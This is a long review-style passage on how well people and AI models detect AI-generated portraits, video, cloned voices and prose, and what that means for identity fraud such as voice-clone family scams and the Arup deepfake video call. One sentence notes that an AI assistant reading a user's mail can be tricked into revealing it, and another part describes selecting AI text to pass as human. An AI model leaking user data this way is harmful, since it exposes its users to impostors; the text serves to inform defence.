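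The leaning matters more when artificial faces are rare. If 50 of 1,000 profile pictures were artificial and the rates in the table held, the human participants would flag 42 of the artificial pictures and 136 of the real ones. Claude-fable-5 would flag all 50 artificial pictures and 216 real ones, so about four out of five of the pictures it flagged would be real. Gpt-5.6-sol would flag 44 artificial pictures and only about 14 real ones, but the 14 is very uncertain because it comes from a single mistake on 66 photographs.

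In principle, a user can correct a model's bias toward answering "real" or "artificial" by acting only on its most confident answers, but no such adjustment can make the model better at telling the two apart. Claude-opus-4.8 and llama-4-maverick were biased in opposite directions, and both were worse than the leading models at distinguishing real portraits from artificial ones.

The models were also less consistent than their scores suggest. When Kim and colleagues changed the four practice portraits and ran the test again, about a quarter of the answers changed at least once over six runs, partly from random variation. Gpt-5.6-sol averaged 92.1% across five sets of practice portraits but scored 84.5% with one of them. The models' explanations were a poor guide to their accuracy, since they often cited overly smooth skin both when they caught an artificial portrait and when they wrongly rejected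 a real one.

The portraits had been online since August 2025, and the researchers later released data identifying the artificial ones, so some models may have been trained on the answers. The test also covers only two generators. Software built to detect fakes can fail badly when the material changes. In Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' experiments, one such program classified 97% of StyleGAN2 and real portraits correctly. On a set of older deepfake videos, the better of two video programs was right only 49% of the time, compared with 63% for people.

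### What sound adds to video

A video gives viewers more to judge than a portrait does, including movement and often a voice. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) separated these cues in a series of experiments with 2,215 participants. In the first, they presented each of 32 short speeches attributed to Joe Biden and Donald Trump, half of them fabricated, as a transcript, a sound recording, a silent video or a full video.

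Participants judged 57% of the speeches correctly from transcripts, 64% from silent video, 81% from sound alone and 86% from video with sound. Adding sound to silent video improved accuracy by 22 percentage points, compared with only five for adding video to sound. The words alone helped little, even though the speakers were two of the most familiar politicians in the world.

Voice actors supplied the fabricated speech in that experiment. In the next one, Groh and colleagues also used text-to-speech software they had adapted to the two presidents' voices. People caught 83% of the improved deepfakes with an actor's voice but only 72% of those with a synthetic one. The technology was from 2023, so sound may help viewers less today.

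### The newest video generators

Most tests of current video generators leave out the sound. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) collected clips of one person speaking to a camera, at a podium or in a studio, and used seven recent generators to make artificial versions. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched muted five-second clips. They correctly identified 52.6% of the artificial clips and 76% of the real ones.

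The volunteers had some ability to tell artificial clips from real ones, although Shykula and colleagues describe the first figure as barely above chance and write in their subtitle that we can no longer tell fake from real. People who were only guessing would have called real clips fake as often as artificial ones, but the volunteers called only 24% of the real clips fake. They were about 2.2 times as likely to call a clip fake if it was artificial (a likelihood ratio of about 2.2). Their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.8, and they leaned towards judging clips to be real.

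In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) found a similar level of ability in a larger sample. In November 2025 they showed 973 American adults silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them generated by OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 or Midjourney. Accuracy averaged 62.5%, with a d′ of 0.66 and almost no bias towards answering "real" or "generated". On average, participants predicted their own scores well but overestimated their standing relative to other people by about 13 percentile points. Those who were overconfident in their individual judgements were also more willing to share the clips.

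People could not detect the output of some generators at all, which these averages do not show. In Shykula and colleagues' experiment, volunteers caught about 76% of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 and 48% of those from Veo 3.1. They caught 25% of the clips from one version of Lightricks's LTX 2.3, almost exactly as often as they called real clips fake. That version had animated the first frame of a real video, so the person, the room and the lighting all came from real footage.

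Someone who wants to impersonate a particular person would probably also start from a photograph. In a test with 87 people a year earlier, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, found that viewers caught 79% of the clips that an older Lightricks model had made from a still image, but only 43% of those that Veo 3 had made from text alone. This experiment and the later one used different clips and viewers, so they don't measure the rate of progress, but they show that advice about which kind of fake is easy to spot can go out of date within a year.

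In a study by Sarfraz and colleagues, half of the video clips were artificial, and viewers answered "AI" for about 47% of all clips. These averages don't support the researchers' conclusion that people tend to assume videos are synthetic. Real footage of natural scenery was an exception, since viewers called about half of it artificial.

Software did not reliably detect generated clips either. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detection programs on a scale where 50 means guessing and 100 means perfect separation, and the best scored 69.7. After they retrained that program on clips from one recent generator, it scored above 93 on three of the four commercial generators, but retraining it on another generator's clips made it slightly worse on average. People and programs also differed in which clips they could detect, with several programs doing comparatively well on the LTX clips that the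 volunteers could not detect.

### Faces in live calls

A live call lets the viewer ask questions and watch for longer than five seconds, and the impostor's software has to work without a pause. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) describes how one public photograph and a consumer graphics card make this possible. The program replaces the impostor's face in each frame as the camera records it, then sends the result to the call through software that imitates a webcam. The paper cites a widely reported case in which someone authorised a US$25 million transfer after a video call with a fake chief financial officer.

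One small experiment tested a defence in which the caller has to turn their head, change expression or cover part of their face at short notice. Such movements can expose errors because the face-swapping program has to produce an unusual view immediately. The experiment included 108 live sessions with six people and two programs, DeepFaceLive and FaceFusion. Some requests improved detection, while others gave little or no benefit. Software judged the results, so the experiment does not measure how well an ordinary person on the call would do.

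Tests with recorded face swaps give only a rough idea of how well people would spot one on a live call. In Shykula and colleagues' study, volunteers caught 69% of the clips made with FaceFusion but only about 44% of those made with InSwapper. Each figure comes from fewer than 200 answers. The volunteers also knew they were looking for fakes, whereas an employee on a work call is usually listening to what the finance chief wants. A fake may be easier to spot if the caller agrees to move about, and harder if the picture is small and blurred.

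### A real face and a trustworthy owner

Detection experiments test whether people can tell real faces from generated ones. But a customer choosing a freelancer wants to know whether that person is honest, and even a perfect detector would not help with that. A swindler can use a real photograph, and an honest programmer may use a generated portrait for privacy.

Nightingale and Farid's trust ratings measure how honest a face looks, which is only weakly related to how a real person behaves. A generated face doesn't belong to a real person whose behaviour it could predict, and its user can generate a hundred faces and keep the one that looks most honest. People would therefore lose very little by learning to ignore how honest a face looks, whether or not they could spot a fake.

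People have more to lose when they use a face to identify someone than when they use it to judge character. An employee who recognises the finance chief on a video call trusts her because of her record, not her features. Live video used to be good evidence that she was the one speaking, because nobody else could appear with her face and answer questions. If a stranger can now do that, the employee can't be sure that the person asking for money is the finance chief, however good her record is.

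## Can a familiar voice or a shared memory still prove who is speaking?

On an ordinary phone call, the employee can't see the finance chief and has to recognise her by her voice. An impostor can use a voice clone, which is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person, to say whatever they want.

### How software copies a voice

*Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023) describes the older way to build a synthetic voice, in which engineers collect many recordings of one speaker and train a machine-learning model on them, often with transcripts so that it can read out new text. Newer systems have already learned from many speakers how voices differ, so they can extract what is distinctive about a new voice from a short sample and read any text in that voice. A speech researcher interviewed on the podcast Across Acoustics said that three to ten seconds of speech can be enough.

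Cloning a voice is also cheap. In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters received a call in an imitation of President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2024) reports that a political consultant paid a magician $150 to make the recording with ElevenLabs, which offered voice cloning for as little as $5 a month.

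Cloning software pronounces most words correctly and is good at copying timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices at the same pitch and volume. Rhythm, stress and emotion are harder to copy because they depend on what the speaker means and feels, and a few seconds of calm speech contain little evidence of how that person pleads or jokes. López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, add that spontaneous speech is full of hesitations, clicks and unfinished words that are difficult to imitate. Clones can also differ from the original without sounding worse. The Acoustical Society of America's *AI voices are easier to understand than human voices* (2026) reports that listeners understood clones better than human speech against background noise.

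### Do the clone and the original sound like one person?

Barrington and colleagues used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 people. In the first of two experiments, 304 listeners heard pairs of short clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some of the voices might be artificial. The median listener answered "same" for 100% of pairs when both clips were real and came from one speaker, 11% when they came from two real people whom software had matched for similar voices, and 83% when one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker.

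Before cloning, a match between two voices was good evidence that the speaker was the same person. Going by these medians, listeners heard a match about nine times as often when both voices belonged to one person as when one belonged to a similar-sounding stranger. With a clone in place of the stranger, the ratio is only 1.2. If half of all urgent callers who want money are impostors, hearing the right voice would once have cut the chance of fraud to 10%. If every impostor uses a clone of this quality, the chance is still about 45%.

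In the second experiment, 300 other listeners heard one clip at a time and said whether it was real or generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices. This is better than guessing, but of little use to someone on the phone. If 5% of callers were using clones, a caller who sounded artificial would have about a 9% chance of using one, and a caller who sounded real would have a 3% chance.

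Earlier software was easier to detect. Mai and colleagues tested 529 people on English and Mandarin speech from a model that was already dated in 2023. When listeners heard one clip at a time, they caught 73% of the fakes. Half of the participants first heard five labelled examples, which raised a score combining accuracy and confidence by less than four points. Replaying the clips didn't help. When listeners could compare real and fake versions of the same sentence, they picked out the fake 86% of the time, but an impostor can make up a new sentence for which no real recording exists.

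In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) used an online game to test how well 1,768 people could spot fake speech from 138 systems. The game revealed the answer after every clip. Players caught 75% of the fakes from an older family of systems but only 61% of those from commercial services. They were right 67% of the time in their first five rounds and 71% after more than fifteen, although people who kept playing may have been better from the start. An automated detector was right 94.5% of the time in the same game, but such programs, like the detectors for faces and video, often do worse on unfamiliar material.

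These results are easier to compare as likelihood ratios, which also take account of the real voices that listeners called artificial.

| Test | Artificial voices caught | Real voices accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mai and colleagues: older model, one clip at a time | 73% | 68% | 2.3 |
| Barrington and colleagues: ElevenLabs, short clips | 61% | 67% | 1.9 |
| Müller and Choong: commercial services | 61% | 64% | 1.7 |
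| López-Jareño and colleagues: ElevenLabs, Spanish audiobooks | 51% | 63% | 1.4 |
| López-Jareño and colleagues: ElevenLabs, Spanish interviews | 71% | 78% | 3.2 |

The two Spanish tests used the same listeners and the same cloning service, so their results probably differ because of the material. Listeners scored close to chance when the speaker read from a book, and did much better with clips of people talking freely. Barrington and colleagues found a similar pattern in a follow-up with 30 listeners. The median listener correctly judged 57% of scripted clips, 77% of unscripted ones and 83% of clips in which the speaker read out a question and then answered it. The unscripted clips also tended to be longer, and the sample was too small to separate the effect of length from that of speaking style. The researchers suggest that someone who doubts a caller should keep them talking and ask open-ended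 questions.

Skill at detecting AI imitation in one medium may not help with another. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) found in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* that people detected both AI-generated faces and voices at rates above chance, but the ability did not generalise between the two.

### Pauses, breaths and "um"

Listeners often point to pauses, breathing, filler words or a flat tone to explain why they think a voice is real or fake. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) collects these reasons from earlier studies and notes that current software can produce breathing at the expected moments. Mai and colleagues found that people named the same features whether they were right or wrong. In Barrington and colleagues' experiments, listeners cited background noise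 79 times, but it had no measurable effect on their accuracy.

Hesitations such as "uh" and "um" are no evidence of a human speaker if they can be scripted. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) wrote the openings of four fraudulent calls, hesitations included, and had both people and a commercial speech program perform them. The 22 listeners identified the voices correctly only 37.5% of the time. The paper reports a sensitivity (d′) near zero, but accuracy that far below 50% would normally mean a negative d′, since listeners were mistaking the artificial voices for human and the human voices for artificial. Listeners probably did this because the two human speakers, hired online, had to read out hesitations somebody else had written, which may well have sounded less natural than the software. With only two human voices and two artificial ones, the experiment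 is weak evidence about voices in general, but it does show that software can perform scripted hesitations too.

Like the viewers in the video tests, these listeners could give the voices their full attention. Gohsen and colleagues tested a mild distraction by giving 30 people a memory task, matching each stimulus to the one before it, while they listened to real and cloned newsreaders. The task did not reduce their accuracy overall. But it is much less distracting than hearing a daughter in tears, so a stronger distraction could still reduce accuracy.

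### Does knowing the person help?

Most of these experiments used strangers' voices, and a father might notice something wrong in a clone of his daughter's voice that a stranger would miss. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, a study of unfamiliar voices, raises this possibility and cites earlier research suggesting that people have detailed and robust memories of the voices of partners and friends, but make more mistakes with voices they know only slightly.

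Direct evidence on whether knowing a voice helps people detect an imitation is mixed. López-Jareño and colleagues mention an earlier survey in which 200 people were correct about 50% of the time with unfamiliar voices and about 80% with familiar ones. In their own experiment, 28 Spanish listeners judged clips of Spanish celebrities and said whether they knew each voice. Accuracy was 76.7% for voices they knew and 73.9% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With so few listeners and only 20 clips, the experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit. Gohsen and colleagues review a study in which people who heard a clone of a professor they knew recognised it as a clone only 37% of the time.

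In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026) gave an animated character the cloned voice of an online creator and played it to 65 people who followed that creator's work. Participants often commented that the voice resembled the creator's but was not quite right. This suggests that people who know a voice can hear the flaws in a clone of it, at least in one made with the freely available program used here. But these participants had just been asked about the creator, and the voice came from a stiff cartoon figure, so they had good reason to find it odd.

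The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the creator's reputation would carry over to the character, and it hardly did. The known voice did not bring participants' ratings of the character's trustworthiness, competence or likability closer to their ratings of the creator. Of the eight qualities measured, only extraversion moved significantly in that direction, and with eight separate tests, one such result could well be chance. This is reassuring about cartoon characters, but it has little bearing on fraud, where the victim believes the caller really is his daughter.

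In August 2026, the University of York announced a study in which members of the public will compare genuine recordings of Sir Michael Caine with a clone of his voice that he licensed to ElevenLabs (*Sir Michael Caine lends his voice to AI deepfake research*, 2026). The announcement gives no results. Even a clear result would concern a voice that most people know from hearing him perform lines in films, not from talking with him.

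A father's familiarity with his daughter's voice probably gives him some protection, but nobody has shown how much. He may have heard her speak for twenty years, but perhaps seldom while she was sobbing into a phone after a car crash. In July 2025 an American woman, Sharon Brightwell, lost $15,000 after a call in which she believed she heard her daughter crying about an accident. "There is nobody that could convince me that it wasn't her," she said, according to Live Science's *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices*. Her case shows that even a parent can be fooled, but her certainty cannot establish that the voice was cloned, because human impostors were making calls like this long before cloning.

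### Voices that persuade without impersonating anyone

A voice can also influence people who have no idea whose it is. Kimberly Hyun of the University of Cincinnati measured how closely the timbre of a speaker's voice resembled the listener's own. According to the university's *UC research*, she analyzed entrepreneurs' pitches to investors from 14 seasons of the television show Shark Tank and found that entrepreneurs did better with investors whose voices resembled theirs. In more than 2,000 campaigns on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, where speakers address many listeners rather than one, those with a more average-sounding voice raised more from each contributor. In four experiments with advertisements, people also placed more trust in voices similar to their own.

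The television and Kickstarter data show only a correlation, since people who sound alike may also share an accent or a background. The experiments make a causal effect more plausible, and *AI-determined similarity increases likability and trustworthiness of human voices* (2025) reports an effect in the same direction. The university's summary suggests that people also comply more readily with voices that sound like friends or relatives, but the experiments it describes measured resemblance to the listener or to an average voice and did not test clones of friends.

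If the effect is real, a company or a fraudster could use speech software to make a sales voice sound more like each customer's own. Such a voice has almost no validity as a cue, because sounding like the customer is unrelated to the quality of the product. Checking the caller's identity would not help, since the caller may be who they say they are.

### Holding a conversation

An impostor who wants a bank transfer usually has to answer questions, which the Biden recording did not, and in 2025 AI systems were still poor at sounding human in conversation. *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a Turing test, in which people try to tell machines from humans, of nine systems that reply to speech with speech, including versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Volunteers talked with the systems for 20 to 60 seconds in a recording studio. Visitors to a website then listened to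 these conversations and to others between two people, and judged whether the second speaker was human. By September 2025, 397 visitors had made 2,968 judgements.

No system passed, even though the researchers had made the task easier for the systems by evening out the pauses between turns and removing conversations in which a system said it was an AI. Listeners took the systems for human 7% to 31% of the time, depending on the system, compared with 87% for people speaking English and 70% for people speaking Chinese.

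Raters scored the AI systems close to humans on logical coherence and on remembering what had already been said. The systems' delivery revealed that they weren't human, because their rhythm was too regular, they stressed the wrong words or none, and they showed too little emotion. People who knew AI well identified the speaker correctly 79% of the time, compared with 64% of the time for those who knew it least.

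This is less reassuring than it seems, because a human impostor can still do the talking. Voice conversion software makes one person's speech sound like another's, so a fraudster can supply the timing, emotion and answers while the software changes the sound of the voice. Li and colleagues did not test listeners on conversations of this kind.

The systems have also improved since. In October 2026 the San Francisco company Tavus announced Griffin-Lite, a model that listens, talks and generates a moving picture of a person from a single photograph. It decides more than once a second whether to speak, murmur agreement, interrupt or wait. *首次通过“视频图灵测试”，新AI模型在视频对话中的表现几可乱真* (张, 2026) reports that in the company's own test, 54 people each had a one-minute video call without knowing who or what was on the other end, and 26 of them (48%) thought they were talking to a human. Only 2.4% had thought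 so of the previous system. The report gives no figure for how often people recognised a real human in the same test, and with 54 callers the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 61%. The test also didn't involve imitating someone the caller knew. Even so, such a large rise in one generation makes the results from 2025 a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026. Tavus has released the model only to a small group of testers, because people too easily mistake it for a human.

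Sounding human and being competent are separate abilities. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on tasks that involved following an organisation's rules over a long conversation. GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text, but voice agents completed 26% to 38% with background noise and varied accents. In early 2026, it may therefore have been easier to detect an AI caller by its confusion over a complicated request than by a flat voice.

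### What only she would know

If the father can't be sure of the voice, he can test what the caller knows. Shared memories, in-jokes and knowledge of a workplace are informal versions of the proofs of knowledge discussed earlier, because the real daughter can answer questions that a stranger can't. The reliability of this test depends on how many other people could find out the answer, however personal it feels, and that number has grown in four ways.

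People publish many of the details that might be used to prove who they are. A holiday photograph can show who went and when, and a professional networking profile can show a person's manager, department and current project. Data breaches expose more, including addresses, old passwords and whole email archives. A family joke told only at the kitchen table may leave no record, but one shared in a group chat is stored on every member's phone and perhaps in several backups. At work, one stolen email thread can reveal a supplier's name, an invoice number and how the finance chief signs off.

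Language models can also work out who someone is from scattered details. A person who never names their employer or home town online may mention a tram line, a type of laboratory equipment and a local race, and a model can put these together far faster than a human investigator. In early 2026, Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues published experiments on linking pseudonymous accounts to their owners or to the owners' other accounts. Set so that nine out of ten of the links it proposed were correct, their best system found up to 68% of the true matches, while conventional methods found almost none. The researchers used accounts whose true matches they already knew, and someone who posts rarely would be harder to identify. But pseudonyms have become less reliable at hiding who wrote a post about an illness or a divorce.

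AI assistants are the newest way for impostors to learn private details. An assistant that reads its user's messages and calendar to answer on their behalf has access to most of what a close colleague would know. Anyone who takes over the account, or tricks the assistant into revealing what it has read, can ask it for the relevant details instead of searching through years of email.

Personal details also make deception more effective. In 2024, Fredrik Heiding and colleagues sent 101 volunteers phishing emails, which try to lure people into clicking a harmful link. Of those who got a generic message, 12% clicked. When an AI system had researched each person online and written the email by itself, 54% clicked, the same share as for emails by human experts. These percentages are rough because the volunteers were split into four groups, and clicking a link is a much smaller commitment than making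 a bank transfer. The AI system's match with the experts matters more than the exact rate, because the experts' time used to limit how many people a fraudster could research.

Institutions that routinely check identities have largely stopped accepting personal knowledge as proof. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the digital identity guidelines that federal agencies follow. The 2025 revision forbids agencies from using knowledge-based verification, which confirms an applicant's identity by asking about details such as past addresses or loans. NIST also does not accept answers to security questions, such as the name of a first pet, for logging in.

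A father has an advantage over a bank because he can ask about things that nobody wrote down, but he has to be the one who asks. An impostor who has learned 30% of what father and daughter have in common will sound as well informed as the real daughter if they choose what to mention. If the father picks a topic at random, the impostor can answer 30% of the time and his daughter perhaps 90%, so a correct answer is three times as likely from the daughter. Two correct answers are nine times as likely from her, provided the second question does not depend on the same source. The pet name and the trip in the father's phone call were weak evidence partly because the caller volunteered them.

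Asking a caller about a shared memory can mislead. A daughter who really has been in an accident may be too upset to remember the name of a campsite, so her failure to answer doesn't prove fraud. A father can also give answers away. If he asks "Is this about the car we looked at in March?", he has told the caller about the car.

### How cues support one another

Fraudsters rarely rely on a single cue. In a 2019 experiment, researchers placed fake scam calls to 3,000 people at a university. *Users really do answer telephone scams* reports that a falsified caller ID, which makes a call appear to come from a trusted number, made people significantly more likely to reveal their Social Security number. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) combined a falsified caller ID with a cloned voice. The researchers recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends, cloned one person's voice in each pair, and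 placed a scam call to the other from what looked like the first person's number. Participants found the combination highly persuasive and thought it would work best in a family emergency. The study had 14 participants and based its analysis on interviews, so it doesn't show how often such a scam would succeed.

The emergency adds to the effect of a cloned voice. In *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, a call from a "sister in distress" in a cloned voice produced the highest willingness to comply of all the scams tested, at 36.1%. But a donation appeal in a human voice reached 32.6%, so the plea for help may matter as much as the technology. Both figures are based on what people said they would do, and they include people who were unsure as well as those who said yes.

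Official statistics do not show how much of this fraud uses AI. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, received reports of $2.95 billion in losses to impostor scams in 2024. That total covers every kind of impersonation, including plain emails and human callers, and omits losses that victims never reported.

The US$25 million video-call fraud mentioned earlier shows how several cues together can overcome a suspicion raised by one of them. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received an email about a confidential transaction that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in the UK. The employee suspected phishing. But on a video call that followed, the finance chief and several colleagues looked and sounded as they should, so the employee put the doubts aside and made the payment in 15 transfers. According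 to the Hong Kong police, everyone else on the call was fake. The impostors had built the figures from existing footage, and the figures mostly gave instructions and hardly interacted with the employee.

The employee seemed to have a great deal of evidence, but the cues were not independent, because an impostor able to fake the finance chief's face could also fake her voice and her colleagues. The employee was right to doubt the email, but everything they then saw and heard on the call came from sources the impostors controlled. The employee discovered the fraud only after contacting the company's head office.

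## What does a person's writing still reveal?

The fraud at Arup began with an email, so the employee had little to judge it by except the sender's address and the writing. Readers usually assume that a human wrote what they are reading, and then infer a good deal about that person. Correct grammar and a wide vocabulary suggest education, and a message that answers the actual question suggests care. Jokes and warmth hint at the writer's personality. A regional turn of phrase or a doctor's abbreviations suggest that the writer belongs to a particular group.

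A chatbot can now correct a non-native speaker's grammar, supply a profession's vocabulary or make a curt message friendly, so polish, jargon and warmth are much weaker evidence about the sender. Signs of care have also become less informative, as tailored proposals did on Freelancer.com.

Readers also assume that writers know and believe what their text says. Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) had AI models rework real posts for *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, sometimes telling the model to add an idea the author had not included. Readers rated the posts with an added idea about 0.23 points more trustworthy, on a five-point scale, than posts the model had only refined. The scale included whether the author seemed to know the topic, but the author had neither thought of the new idea nor checked it.

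Writers who use a language model may also know their own text less well. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) describes a small experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues in which people who wrote essays with a language model were less able to quote them immediately afterwards. A good essay is therefore weaker evidence that its author understands the subject.

If a person writes the draft and AI only improves the wording, the result still shows what that person wanted to say. But a reader who sees only the finished text can't easily tell whether AI improved the wording or supplied the ideas.

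### Shared rules that were wrong

The best-known study of whether readers can recognise AI prose predates most people's experience of chatbots. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023) reports six experiments in which 4,600 people read self-descriptions by freelancers, Airbnb hosts and users of a dating site. Half were real, and the rest came from versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 that the researchers had trained on such profiles. In the three main experiments, participants identified the source correctly only 50% to 52% of the time. They did no better in the dating experiment when offered a bonus for accuracy, or with the freelancers' profiles when told after each answer whether they were right.

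The participants agreed with one another slightly more often than they would have by guessing, which suggests that they shared some rules. They took first-person pronouns, contractions and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, but the pronouns and family topics were about as common in the AI profiles as in the human ones. They associated long words and unusual word pairs with AI, although real people had used more of both. Grammatical mistakes made them slightly more likely to suspect AI, but the AI profiles contained fewer mistakes.

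A separate group of 1,300 people marked which profiles seemed nonsensical or repetitive. A simple rule based on those two cues would have been right 58.8% of the time. In lens model terms, participants gave the cues the wrong weights, but these two cues were also too weak for anyone to judge well by them.

Jakesch and colleagues then showed that a deceiver could exploit these mistaken rules. They trained programs to predict which profiles people would take for human, generated many new ones, and kept the highest-scoring fifth. New participants judged 65.7% of the selected profiles to be human, compared with 51.7% of profiles that humans had written. Selection alone made the difference, as it can with profile photographs.

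GPT-2 and GPT-3 are now old, and nonsense is no longer a useful sign of AI. But the selection method would work with any model, as long as readers still share mistaken ideas about how humans write.

### Readers who write with AI

Some readers are far better at recognizing AI writing. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid nine freelancers to judge whether AI had written each of 60 non-fiction articles. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and GPT-4o wrote the other half to match their headlines. The four freelancers who seldom or never wrote with AI performed close to chance. The five who often wrote with AI identified 92.7% of the AI articles and mistook only 3.3% of the human ones for AI, so they were about 28 times as likely to flag an AI article as a human one. But if only 5% of articles were written by AI, about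 two in five of the articles such a reader flagged would have been written by people.

The experienced readers knew which words AI overused at the time, such as "testament" and "crucial". They also noticed predictable sentence patterns, lists of three things, vaguely optimistic endings, and expert quotations that all sounded like the rest of the article. One reader noticed the names AI gave to invented people. About two thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet included an Emily or a Sarah. The inexperienced readers treated any fancy word as a sign of AI and expected humans to make fewer grammatical errors than AI, much as Jakesch and colleagues' participants had.

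The five experienced readers next judged four more sets of 60 articles. In one set, AI had paraphrased its own articles, and the readers' majority verdict was still right on all 60. The researchers then collected the readers' clues in a guidebook and told o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, to write articles that avoided those clues. The majority was again right on every article. Across all five sets, 300 articles in total, it was wrong only once.

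Individual readers were less reliable than the five together. One identified 87% of the first GPT-4o articles as AI-written, but only 17% of those by o1-pro and none of those written with the guidebook. This reader took slang and contractions as signs of a human writer. Another wrongly suspected 30% of the human articles in the set that included articles by Claude. The five seldom all made the same mistake because they relied on different clues, but a teacher or an employer usually reads alone.

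Five people are too few to show how common this skill is. One of them stood out in a first trial, and the researchers recruited the other four for their similar backgrounds. The five used AI for work such as editing and copywriting, so their success may owe as much to careful reading as to practice with chatbots. Working with texts professionally is not enough by itself. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such tests, includes one in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones.

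### Advice from strangers about health

Authorship matters on a health forum because a reader may change a treatment on the advice of a stranger who seems to be a doctor or to have the same illness. In *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026) tested whether members of such a forum could spot AI advice. They showed 252 people in the UK three replies each to questions about either diabetes or back pain. Some replies came from verified medical professionals on Reddit and others from GPT-3.5, which was already an old model when the paper appeared. The researchers had removed the model's warnings that it was not a doctor.

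Half of the participants had the condition in question or lived with someone who did, but they were no better than the others at recognising the AI replies. Training with marked-up examples and feedback made no measurable difference either. Accuracy did differ by topic, at about 67% for back pain and 47% for diabetes.

The participants' comments suggest a reason. Readers of the AI replies mentioned signs of emotion 29 times for diabetes and once for back pain. They more often found the back pain advice formal or generic, and one wanted it to lose the "vagueness, waffle and arse-covering". The same model wrote both sets, so a warm tone did not show whether a reply came from a person. However, the experiment used only three questions for each condition, and the diabetes replies were longer, so the difference may be due to those particular texts.

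### Tests with newer models

An experiment by Joos and colleagues, published in November 2026, used a more recent model and a more common task, asking AI to improve a draft. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 3, a small Google model, rework six LinkedIn posts from before 2020. The 214 participants were right in 49.1% of their judgements, which the researchers describe as near chance.

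That figure understates how well participants could tell altered posts from originals, because it counts "don't know" as a wrong answer and three of the four posts each person saw were AI-altered. Participants suspected 43% of the altered posts and 22% of the originals. Their sensitivity to the difference (d′) was about 0.6, and they leaned strongly towards assuming a human had written the post.

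| Readers and texts | AI texts called AI | Human texts called AI | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues: experienced readers, GPT-4o articles | 93% | 3% | 28 |
| Russell and colleagues: inexperienced readers, same articles | 57% | 52% | 1.1 |
| *Is it Cake or is it AI?*: lecturers, academic texts | 57% | 36% | 1.6 |
| Joos and colleagues: LinkedIn users, AI-altered posts | 43% | 22% | 1.9 |

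Asking the model not to sound like AI did not make its posts harder to detect. Participants recognised 45% of the posts written with that instruction and 39% of those where the researchers had only asked the model to refine the text. They also recognised Claude's posts more often than those by the much smaller Gemma model, so a more capable model isn't necessarily harder to detect.

A skilled reader can still often tell recent AI prose from human writing. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), one informed reader judged 120 introductions to research papers without knowing which ones Claude had written, and was right about 108. This is only one person's result, and Claude wrote its introductions in full, whereas the LinkedIn posts began as human drafts.

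### What AI models can tell from the same text

AI models now recognise AI prose much better than most people do. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on about 36,000 documents, including essays, news and fiction. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the texts that AI had written in full and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts in English. Prose therefore still contains evidence of whether AI wrote it, but most readers miss or misread that evidence.

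The models were worse at detecting AI use when AI had reworked a human draft. In a smaller sample, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 caught 81% of such texts, compared with 96.5% of entirely AI-written ones. Some of the edits were so light that a reader might reasonably call the result human. The models also judged whether a person or an AI had come up with the ideas, and Fable 5.2 was right 97% of the time on average. According to Desai and colleagues, precise factual and technical detail pointed to human ideas, while openly stated morals pointed to AI.

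Prose can even reveal who wrote it. Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, without searching the web or choosing from a list of names. Neither the reviews nor their authors' names had been public. It also named the account behind 69% of comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in the past year. People who have published little are much harder to identify. Another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, named fewer than 2% of authors it reported having no knowledge of. Having AI rewrite a text hides its author only partly, because the subject matter and arguments remain.

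A familiar style is still not good proof of identity. Desai and colleagues tested genuine texts and no forgeries. An email that sounds like the finance chief may come from her or from an impostor who has given a chatbot a hundred of her old messages to imitate.

### Are people starting to write like chatbots?

Experienced readers spot AI writing by how it differs from ordinary human prose. If people adopt AI's habits, those readers will wrongly suspect more human writers, even if AI's writing stays the same.

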